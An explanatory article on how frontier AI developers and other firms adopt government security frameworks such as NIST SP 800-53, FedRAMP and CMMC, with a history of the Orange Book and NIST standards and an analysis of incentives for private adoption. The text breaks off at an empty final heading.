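# How far AI companies adopt government security frameworks and feed operational lessons back to government

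## What is a government security framework, and what counts as adopting one?

A government security framework is a document in which a public body sets out how an organisation should protect its computer systems or manage risk. Some frameworks are legally binding and others are voluntary. Hospitals, power companies and cloud providers work under them, and several of the companies that build advanced AI now name them in their own security policies. A company that runs large systems learns which safeguards are effective, which ones its staff bypass and which attacks nobody planned for, and the officials who write frameworks need that information.

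The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes most of the American guidance. It is not a regulator, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, most organisations that use its Cybersecurity Framework do so by choice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level of their day. Frontier developers are the companies that build such models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, adds to that definition the condition that the models pose elevated risks if someone misuses, steals or compromises them. Theft here mostly means copying the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

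### Four kinds of public document

Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) lists 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (NIST, 2024). Each outcome describes a result, and organisations choose how to achieve it, though NIST points them to controls that might work. Under outcome PR.AA-05, for example, an organisation sets its access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and builds in "least privilege and separation of duties". Least privilege means that people have only the access their jobs require. Separation of duties means that no single person controls every step of a sensitive action.

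SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of controls, which are specific safeguards. It contains about 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). A working group from civil, defence and intelligence agencies wrote the current revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), under a statute that makes NIST responsible for minimum security requirements for federal systems. Even a federal agency applies only some of these controls. It starts from a baseline, a shorter selection that NIST publishes in a companion volume, and tailors it. Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, so two organisations can apply the same control and protect quite different things.

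No comparable catalogue existed for AI when Ee and colleagues wrote. Since 2025, NIST has been adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems, including model weights. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, uses "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". In October 2026, the page still listed controls for AI developers as a proposed use case, and the available draft was an annotated outline about predictive AI. NIST has also proposed mapping SP 800-53 to the security-critical parts of AI models, if it can find the resources.

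An authorisation programme also requires official approval. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies. To sell to them, a provider must pass an assessment against FedRAMP's security requirements and then accept continued monitoring, including automated scans for weaknesses. Providers that don't want federal customers can ignore FedRAMP. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in authorisation have led some agencies to use uncertified services.

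Organisations cannot choose whether to follow a binding regulation that applies to them. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the rules under it require more than a million American health care providers, insurers and related entities to protect patient data. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces them, and penalties range from fines to prison for the worst violations.

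| Kind of document | Example | Who writes or runs it | Who must follow it | Who may use it by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of outcomes | CSF | NIST | Federal agencies, and firms whose customers or partners demand it | Any organisation |
| Catalogue of controls | SP 800-53 | NIST, with defence and intelligence agencies | Federal agencies, outside national security systems | Any organisation |
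| Authorisation programme | FedRAMP | General Services Administration | Cloud providers that want federal agencies as customers | Any cloud provider may decide to seek that business |
| Binding regulation | HIPAA | Congress and the Department of Health and Human Services | Health care providers, insurers and related entities | Not applicable |

A framework's legal force and its level of detail vary separately. SP 800-53 is very detailed, but a private company may ignore it. Under the federal programme for chemical plants, whose legal authority expired in 2023, high-risk facilities had a legal duty to meet 18 performance standards but could choose how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues call the detailed style prescriptive and the other outcome-based, and they find drawbacks in both. Assessors can check compliance with a prescriptive rule with little argument, though some of the experts they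 interviewed thought such rules too rigid and likely to encourage box-ticking. Outcome-based rules can suit unusual sites and new technology, but somebody has to judge whether a company's chosen measures are good enough, and small organisations struggle to show that theirs are.

### Four depths of adoption

A company that says "We follow NIST" may mean that a lawyer put the name in a policy or that an outside assessor spent a month trying to break in. Adoption can be split into four levels. A framework is *cited* when a company names it, *mapped* when the company has matched its own measures to the framework's items, *implemented* when the company operates those measures across a stated scope, and *verified* when an outsider has checked.

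These categories are not NIST's own. NIST's four CSF "Tiers", from Partial to Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation manages its risks and do not require outside review. NIST does not certify use of the CSF and has no plans to start, so verification has to come from a customer, a regulator or a hired auditor.

A company can adopt a framework to different depths on different systems. NIST's CSF allows for this by letting an organisation describe its position in any number of profiles, such as one for the whole organisation and another for its financial systems alone. A frontier developer might hold a FedRAMP authorisation for the service it sells to government, run similar controls without an audit on the servers for its ordinary customers, and have only a mapping for the research cluster where it trains its next model. The statement "this company has adopted SP 800-53" would be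 true of the government service but close to meaningless for the research cluster, which may well hold the weights that a thief wants most.

### A worked example: two people to copy the weights

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, includes a control that suits model weights well. AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", is the second enhancement to the access control AC-3. It requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for certain "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions" that it specifies. NIST explains that two authorised individuals must approve the action before it goes ahead, to reduce the risk from insiders. It adds that organisations should consider rotating the duty so that two approvers do not collude. NIST applies the same idea elsewhere in the catalogue to system changes, the deletion of backups and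 the wiping of storage media.

Suppose a frontier developer fills the blank with "copying model weights out of the company's storage". It still has to decide what counts as copying. Software routinely copies weights onto the machines that serve users, and requiring human approval for each copy would stop the service. A workable rule would probably require approval for any copy that a person starts and for any change to the list of places where software may copy weights on its own.

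At the *cited* depth, the company could truthfully write, "Our security programme draws on NIST SP 800-53." An outsider would learn that the company knows of the catalogue, but nothing about how it protects the weights, because AC-3(2) is one of about a thousand items and the company has not mentioned it. NIST anticipates this sort of adoption in its notes on access control policy: "Simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure."

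At the *mapped* level, the statement becomes, "Our rule that two people approve exports of model weights corresponds to AC-3(2)." An outsider now knows that the company has such a rule on paper and, if the company publishes the whole mapping, can also see which controls have no counterpart. The outsider still can't tell whether the storage system refuses a request with only one approval or a manager has merely asked staff to check with a colleague. A mapping may even describe intentions, since a CSF profile of an organisation's current position can include outcomes that it is only "attempting to achieve".

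A company that has *implemented* a control can make a claim that is much easier to disprove: "Since 1 March our storage system has blocked every export of our released models' weights unless two authorised employees approve. The rule does not yet extend to the research cluster." This claim has a date, a scope and an admitted gap, and a leak or a whistleblower could prove it false. It may also carry legal risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, notes in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) that the Federal Trade Commission has alleged deception where it believed companies had not lived up to their public statements about data security. A vague citation presumably gives the commission much less basis for such an allegation.

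Outsiders still have only the company's word, and signed statements of this kind, called attestations, have a poor record. Mitch and colleagues describe how the Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits of a sample in 2019 found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic control. Health officials found similar problems when they began auditing organisations under HIPAA that had until then mostly assessed themselves. Many frontier developers have far more money and expertise than clinics and defence suppliers, so the failure rate may not apply to them, but the reason for checking still does.

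For the *verified* depth, the company might write, "In June an independent assessor tried to export weights from our production storage with one approval and could not." This is much stronger evidence, though how much stronger depends on details that companies often leave out. Trying to copy the weights is a stronger test than reading the policy. Another enhancement, AC-3(10), lets an organisation allow certain roles to override access controls under conditions it defines, provided that the system keeps an audit record. If the assessor never examined the override, one person might still be able to export the weights in an emergency. Outside checks can also be poor. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools that assessors use in the payment card industry. Some of the tools missed known vulnerabilities, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates.

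Deep adoption of a framework doesn't guarantee strong protection. A company could fill the blank in AC-3(2) with some trivial action, pass an audit of it and leave the weights open to any engineer. RAND has a separate scale of security levels for how capable an attacker the defences would stop. Companies also have sound reasons to keep the details of their defences private, so a developer that has published only a citation may be running the control everywhere. Outsiders who grade a company on its disclosures therefore can't assume that it does nothing more.

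### How lessons get back to the authors

The people who operate a control are usually the ones who discover that it is badly designed. After six months of requiring two approvals, the developer may find that the control fails in practice because approvers accept requests from colleagues they trust without checking them. It may find the control too burdensome, since an engineer repairing an outage at three in the morning has to wake somebody up. NIST recognises a version of this problem and tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response. Or the developer may find that the control misses a threat, such as an intruder who takes over the software account that copies weights automatically and so never needs a human approver. Each of these findings is an operational lesson, meaning knowledge that comes from running, testing or defending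 real systems, and NIST can act on it only if someone passes it on.

Comments on drafts are the most open channel for feedback to government. NIST took feedback on its predictive AI outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), at a workshop on 14 January, in a Slack channel and by email, with a deadline of 13 February for comments that would shape the next draft. Feedback can affect what NIST works on as well as how it words its documents. In its announcement *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST attributes its plan for AI-specific guidelines to what stakeholders said at an earlier workshop. But comments on SP 800-53 are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, and a company is unlikely to describe an unrepaired weakness in a comment that attackers could request.

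NIST also learns from documents that weren't sent to it, including industry publications. It expects to improve SP 800-53 by studying mappings between its standards and those of other organisations, because a gap on the NIST side may indicate a missing control. A frontier developer that published a full mapping of its own measures would provide much the same evidence.

Other channels suit more sensitive lessons. In joint testing, government and company staff examine a model or a set of defences together, so officials see failures themselves instead of relying on the company's account. Companies also file incident reports describing what went wrong in an actual case, sometimes because a law or contract requires them to. Shared threat information covers who is attacking and how, including failed attempts, and the government may know more about this than the company. Mitch and colleagues recommend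 a single federal contact for AI developers and clearer legal protection for those that share such information. Staff who move between companies and government, by secondment or ordinary hiring, bring know-how that people rarely write down, such as which approvals engineers click through without reading.

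## What happened when governments first set security standards for the computer industry?

Until the 1960s, computer security mostly meant locking the computer room. A lock was no longer enough once time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, because one user might read another's files. The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a cargo and passenger service that was mostly unclassified, but a few missions were secret and used the same aircraft and crews. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that by 1970 the command wanted to run all of this on one set of mainframes, which staff without security clearances would also use.

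Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired a Defense Department task force on the problem from 1967 to 1969. It concluded that nobody could build such a system with the technology of the day, and that ordinary commercial software would lack the necessary protections because its designers had not planned for them. The department classified the Ware Report, so at first people outside national security could not read it.

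In 1972, an Air Force panel led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser recommended building computers around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to access information, protects itself from tampering and is small enough for experts to analyse completely. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report, known as the Anderson Report, does not discuss the commercial computer industry. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research and then ask suppliers to build what it had specified. The Air Force, the Pentagon's research agency and Honeywell began rebuilding Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT, along these lines. But some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 the funding had collapsed.

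### From building systems to grading them

In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy so that the department would publish criteria, computer companies would build their ordinary products to meet them, and government staff would evaluate the results. The companies disliked this less than the prospect of building to government specifications. One reason for the change, Marvin Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, was that the department's special-purpose systems were becoming fragile as manufacturers dropped old hardware and engineers moved on. Officials also hoped that a standard would enlarge the market for secure computers and so lower the price, according to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020).

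Walker considered placing the evaluation centre at the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988. The department instead opened it in 1981 at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The centre evaluated products free of charge and gave government buyers a list of those that passed. This was verified adoption, with the government as the outside checker.

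Companies had many chances to influence the criteria. Their engineers had been meeting government experts since the late 1970s, and the first public draft, in May 1982, drew enough comments to fill several file drawers. Sheila Brand, who directed the work, kept a record of how the drafters handled each one. Readers asked for self-contained classes that a buyer could copy into a contract, and the drafters agreed. However, no contract lawyers took part, and Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist and helped write the criteria, regrets that nobody asked experienced procurement officers to review the wording.

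The result appeared in August 1983 and soon became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. A revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), was mandatory for the department's own evaluations. It was meant to show manufacturers what to build, give the department a way to measure how far a system could be trusted, and supply wording for security requirements in purchases. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D, the weakest, to A1, the strongest.

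| Class | Main requirements | Example in the authors' minds in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | The system also traces actions to individuals and records security events | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels on data, with mandatory access control | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
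| B2 | Mandatory control over everything users can reach, a formal model of the security policy, and analysis of hidden channels | Multics, as modified for the Air Force |
| B3 | A reference monitor, with security code kept apart from other code | The abandoned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formally specified and verified design | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications processor |

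The biggest jump is from C to B. In division C, the owner of a file decides who may read it, which is called discretionary access control. This fails if the owner unknowingly runs a program with hidden instructions, because the program has the owner's permissions and can copy the file where others can read it. Division B adds mandatory access control, in which the system labels each file with a classification and stops a program working with Secret data from writing to an Unclassified file, even if the owner wants it to. Two programs might still pass information through a shared resource, such as by changing the amount of free disk space, so B2 requires developers to look for these "covert channels".

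Each class bundles features with assurance, meaning evidence that the features work. Some experts at MITRE, a government research contractor, wanted to let developers choose requirements from separate lists to suit the application. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, objected that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot compare technical designs, and he won the argument. The authors expected companies to enter at C2 and then move up to B1, which staff called "mandatory access control training wheels", and to the classes above it.

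### How evaluation went wrong

The examples in the table come from the 1982 draft and a speech Schell gave that May. Later drafts omitted them, but company engineers had already seen them and planned accordingly. IBM therefore expected a C2 rating for RACF. In 1984 the evaluators gave it a C1, the only C1 they ever awarded.

Accounts differ on why RACF did not earn a C2. Lipner remembers that RACF did not guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought the safeguard would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, says that customers could switch off the audit log to gain speed. Either way, IBM had made a commercial judgement about performance that the criteria did not allow. Lipner adds that a careful reader of the Orange Book should have foreseen the problem, and the rival product ACF2 did earn a C2. The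 case is therefore weak evidence that evaluators invented rules. It shows more clearly that RACF was chosen as a model without being checked against the Orange Book's own requirements.

Vague wording did more damage. C2 required controls over "named objects" such as files and programs, and evaluators had to decide whether a communication channel between two running programs counted as a named object. They also had to decide how far the rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up a tape. Evaluators and company staff argued over such points in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one entry from 1988, "security relevant" covers "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Schaefer recalls that when evaluators asked the authors what a phrase meant, the authors often disagreed with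 one another.

The centre began to treat its rulings as case law. A company could wait anywhere from weeks to years for a ruling on whether its design was acceptable. Rulings also always seemed to add requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". A former company employee told Lipner about a computer that did only administration and ran no untrusted software. The evaluators still insisted that it isolate its security functions from untrusted software.

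Paperwork grew in a similar way. The Orange Book asked for little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, saying they could not understand the products without it. Companies hired staff and contractors to write documents for the evaluators that their own developers did not need. The evaluators did have trouble understanding the products, because many were recent graduates. Experienced engineers preferred building systems to checking other people's. Legal concerns also made the centre wary of advising companies on how to fix a design.

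These operational lessons reached the authors quickly, but they could not act on them. After August 1983 the centre's management would not reopen the text because it feared delaying approval as a department-wide standard, which took until December 1985. Schaefer calls it a bitter pill to have to defend "criteria we knew to be flawed". The rulings then had to address problems that a revision should have fixed.

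Ross Anderson writes that an evaluation took two or three years, by which time the product was obsolete. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that no computer rated by then had been evaluated with network software, although many of them would be connected to networks. A customer who added the software formally voided the rating.

### Few buyers for strong security

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security project that year because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers, and then gave it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

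Customers had good reason to stay away, because mandatory access control was hard to use. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, had seen this himself in 1967 and 1968, when he travelled to the Pentagon almost every week to support users of ADEPT-50, an early system with labelled data. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and it limited access to people who could read all of those files. Users would close a file and then find they could no longer open it. The Naval Research Laboratory later tried a message system built on similar rules, which Lipner describes as almost unusable. The Orange Book nonetheless assumed that commercial customers would want mandatory controls, but by 1990 it was evident that they did not.

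Government purchasing was erratic. After Multics received its B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, because only one product could qualify and the requirement would be anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, a class that had been dropped from the standard because nobody could yet meet it. The centre's director and most of its office chiefs declined to use evaluated products themselves.

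Officials then set a lower target. A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's records suggest that the policy worked, though slowly. The centre completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990, six in 1992 and 17 in the peak year, 1994. It completed 76 from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions and a few evaluations of databases and network components. Of the 76, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. Most companies submitted their standard operating systems, so a government office could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

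### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre accepted only American products, which encouraged European governments to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs into a shared scheme, and companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments merged the American and European schemes into the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries were conducting evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

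The Common Criteria replaced the single scale with protection profiles, each a set of requirements for one type of product, such as a smartcard or a firewall. Anyone could propose a profile. It also kept a European practice that Ross Anderson calls pernicious, in which the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, except at the highest levels. Vendors shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Under the European scheme, authorities could in theory withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but Anderson reports that this never happened.

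Companies also wrote profiles to cover whatever they could easily do. A company might submit the code that starts a device but leave out most of its operating system. The scheme worked badly for products that need security patches every month. For a start-up selling specialised cryptographic hardware, certification could take several years and cost several million euros. Ross Anderson, a severe critic, compares the whole scheme to a rubber crutch. The United Kingdom withdrew from the scheme in 2019.

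Lipner, who worked in the industry, is less scathing but reaches much the same conclusion about results. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and it became evident that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Lipner gives no failure rates. The stronger evidence is that the scheme's own members came to agree, though they had good reason to defend their past work. They concluded that detailed examinations, and the design documents these required, had brought no benefit, and they moved to narrow tests of specific features. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

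The finding mostly concerns products with modest ratings, because few higher-rated products were on sale. It provides little evidence about whether a B3 or A1 system would have resisted attack. Schaefer maintains that the architecture required at B2 and above defeats large classes of attack, but hardly anyone tested this.

### Two verdicts on the Orange Book

Lipner finds it hard to call the Orange Book anything but a failure if its aim was to produce a rich supply of highly secure systems. In 2014, the only such system still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP. There is a stronger case that the Orange Book succeeded in getting basic safeguards into ordinary products. Most major vendors sought C2 ratings, and individual logins, file permissions and audit logs are now normal.

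It is unclear how much the standard contributed to that. RACF and ACF2 were on the market before 1983, so some customers were already paying for access control without any government standard. The purchasing policy probably sped up vendors that would otherwise have waited. Lipner thinks the harm outweighed the good, because researchers and companies spent years on formal models, documents and features that customers never used. Stewart Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, judges the wider sixty-year effort to set security standards and test against them "at best a partial success".

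Schaefer faults the evaluation process more than the standard itself. He thinks companies would not have built trusted systems without a published standard, but that slow, overcautious evaluation drove them away. He still defends the all-or-nothing classes, while the National Research Council wanted looser ones. Its committee pointed out that a company could earn no credit for protecting data against improper changes, which many businesses cared about more than secrecy. Experience with the Common Criteria supports Schaefer on one point, since buyers struggle to compare products when every profile is different. But the original classes were hard to extend. A 1987 supplement applied them to networks, and the committee thought the resulting ratings had little bearing on real networks, which usually combine equipment from many suppliers.

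### NIST's software standards

While the Defense Department worked on secrecy, NIST was trying to standardise government computing in general. A 1965 law, the Brooks Act, required it to develop uniform standards for federal data processing. Bryan Choi reports in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that NIST issued 27 Federal Information Processing Standards in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for states and counties, and 97 more between 1976 and 1986. It has since withdrawn nearly all of them. Choi counted nine still in force in 2024, six of them about cryptography.

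The programming language COBOL was an early success. NIST adopted it as a federal standard in 1972 and tested compilers, the tools that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, because different vendors' compilers handled the same code differently. Within a few years, more than 60 per cent of domestic federal installations used COBOL. NIST fell behind with other languages, approving BASIC in 1980, some 17 years after its invention, and C only in 1991. For a time agencies were supposed to use only approved languages, so government programmers had to work with older and clumsier tools than commercial programmers did. Many ignored the rule, and NIST eventually accepted that agencies could waive it without a written request.

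NIST did no better when it tried to standardise how people write software. A 1976 guideline set out the documents that programmers should produce at each stage. Six years later NIST held a workshop on it and acknowledged that many software users had never heard of it. Attendees more often complained that following the guideline produced nothing useful. In 1983 NIST recommended starting every project with a detailed testing plan, before writing any code. Companies that ignored this advice produced better software for less money, and agencies increasingly bought from them instead of writing their own. Choi attributes NIST's present reliance on voluntary frameworks to these failures.

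### Why encryption was the exception

NIST's encryption standards spread around the world. In 1973 and 1974, NIST asked the public for an algorithm to protect sensitive but unclassified data, and received one candidate, from a researcher at IBM. NIST published it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and outside experts attacked and tested it for two decades. By the early 1990s, DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. Faster computers made it obsolete in 1998.

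An encryption algorithm does one job, so experts can compare its strength and speed with those of rivals, and a laboratory can check whether a product implements it correctly, but nobody could measure the quality of documentation that way. NIST's defenders give more weight to its reputation for neutrality and to the large market that federal purchasing rules create. Choi replies that the same advantages should then have made its other standards succeed. The language standards support his argument, since they also had federal purchasing power behind them. Openness mattered too, as became clear whenever the NSA interfered.

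The NSA reviewed DES before publication. Critics accused it of weakening the algorithm, and later evidence supported them. For the next two decades, the NSA repeatedly stopped NIST from issuing stronger standards. In the early 1990s it pressed NIST to adopt a secret NSA algorithm, known as the Clipper chip after the hardware that contained it. The government would hold master keys that could decrypt any message. Few outsiders knew that NIST had preferred a technique favoured by industry and that the NSA had overruled it. NIST received 318 public comments against the standard and two in favour. It adopted the standard anyway, arguing that a voluntary standard could do no harm, but hardly anyone used the Clipper chip.

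NIST replaced DES through an open international competition and persuaded the NSA to stay in the background. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. It spread widely, and one estimate puts its economic benefit at $250 billion.

The goodwill did not last. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which software makes encryption keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. By 2007, researchers were publicly warning that the NSA might have planted a weakness in the method, but NIST kept it. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden supported the warnings, and NIST immediately advised against using the method. It later withdrew its approval.

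## What makes private firms adopt a public framework?

NIST cannot order a private company to follow its guidance, and good security can cost a company more than it gains. If thieves steal a hospital's records or a chemical plant explodes, patients and neighbours suffer much of the harm. A company may also hold back because its competitors aren't spending on security either. In a RAND study of American compliance regimes, Mitch and colleagues found that officials and industry bodies set them up because they doubted the market alone would produce enough protection. The regimes add a reward for good security, such as a government contract, or a penalty for neglecting it.

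### Conditions on government contracts

The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Schoemaker argues that companies often extend the practices they build for government work to their commercial business. If so, purchasing rules affect far more than federal systems, but the paper does not measure how often companies do this.

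FedRAMP, the programme for authorising cloud services for US federal use, sorts services into low, moderate and high impact, depending on how much harm a breach could do, and sets stricter requirements for the higher levels. A private assessor examines the service and reports to both the company and the government, and a government official decides whether to authorise it. A provider that later falls short can lose its authorisation and its federal customers, so it has a reason to maintain its safeguards after the first assessment. AI companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies face the same conditions.

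A Department of Defense contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. It requires them to report cyber incidents and meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a shorter counterpart to SP 800-53 for systems outside government. Contractors must impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle the information. The clause makes a NIST publication binding on thousands of companies over which NIST has no authority.

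The 2019 audit that showed the weakness of self-assessment covered only nine contractors, but later evidence also raised concerns. Schoemaker cites a 2022 department report on audits of 117 suppliers, which found hundreds of unmet requirements. That might mean only a few failures per supplier, since there were nearly 12,900 requirements to meet if all 110 applied to every supplier. In a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70 per cent claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13 per cent met the minimum requirements. That is a much larger gap, but a survey is weaker evidence than an audit because it depends on what suppliers choose to disclose.

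In a 2021 self-assessment, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in 2022 that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its entry in the department's records until 2023, after investigators had served a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle with the Justice Department. The threat of such a case gives contractors some reason to report honestly even when nobody routinely checks their scores.

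### From self-assessment to certification, and back

After the 2019 audit, Congress told the department to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly checks whether contractors have the safeguards their contracts already require. Its early plans would have required audits of 221,286 companies, but the department cut the number to 78,085 after 850 public comments and protests about cost.

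Some critics also objected on principle. Shortly before he became Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall wrote that private assessors would in effect decide who could bid for a contract, which he considered the government's job. FedRAMP avoids that objection because officials make the final decision. It also needs far fewer audits, and each one covers a single product instead of a whole company. Schoemaker thinks these differences help explain why outside auditing spread more easily under FedRAMP.

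The final version has three levels. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the checks the department planned. The last column of the table shows the position since July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. At every level, companies that pass must affirm each year that they still comply.

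| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check | Check during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information relates to defence; otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
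| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection | 134 | Government assessment every three years | None under CMMC |

Assessments are expensive for the department's suppliers, about three-quarters of which are small businesses. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Schoemaker cites a later estimate of about $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for outside certification. Neither figure includes the cost of the safeguards themselves.

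Assessors were also scarce. GAO found in March 2026 that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessors and had around 100. There were doubts about their quality too. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw) reports that a 2025 audit by the department's inspector general found critical weaknesses in how the department authorised assessment organisations.

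CMMC began with self-assessments on 10 November 2025, and outside certification was due to start on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026, while contractors were hurrying to get certified, the department suspended that second phase and ordered a review, which DefenseScoop reported would take 60 days. The contract clause still applies, but the department now enforces it through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments, largely returning to the method that failed in 2019.

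The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the pause in September. She said that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported a pause and some reform, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). This support is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Her better argument was that a certificate records a company's security at one moment, while threats keep changing. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but not the production-line machinery that the department depends on for its supplies.

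In their comments to the department, contractors complained that it marks sensitive information inconsistently, which makes it hard for them to know what they must protect. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, relays reporting on the department's internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence suppliers. Some respondents blamed assessment fees, but they also frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information was covered. Suspending the outside assessments removes few of those costs, because the safeguards remain compulsory.

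Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. One option was a narrower restart of outside certification, but Hive Systems notes that none had been approved. In December a Florida assessment firm sued over the pause, arguing that the department bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

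Many suppliers seem to be continuing with CMMC despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by the assessment company Redspin in which most respondents either had the Level 2 certificate or were still working towards it. Two other industry surveys, covered in Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026), suggest that suppliers have become more confident of their compliance but less able to demonstrate it. All three surveys came from companies that sell compliance products or services and so have an interest in the results. Still, suppliers that have already paid for most of the work may well finish it, particularly if they expect the requirement to return.

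### Protection from lawsuits

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence against lawsuits claiming that their poor security caused a data breach. A company can defeat such a claim by proving that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The CSF, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and FedRAMP's requirements all qualify, as do some private standards. Companies already regulated under laws such as HIPAA can rely on those rules instead.

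Under the Act, a suitable security programme depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a corner shop does not have to match a bank. After a framework is revised, companies have a year to comply with the new version. A company that adopts no framework does not violate the Act, but it cannot use the defence.

To use the defence, the retailer must have implemented the framework rather than merely cited it, because it has to show that it maintained and complied with its programme. But nobody checks this unless a breach leads to a lawsuit, and a judge or jury then decides long after the damage. The defence also covers only tort claims, such as negligence, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract.

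The incentive is probably modest. Many companies settle such lawsuits before a court examines their security, and a small company may not expect to be sued at all. Companies don't have to register their programmes, so it is hard to count how many adopted a framework because of the law. Even so, in 2021 Utah created a similar defence, and Connecticut protected companies that follow a recognised framework from punitive damages.

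### When volunteering fails

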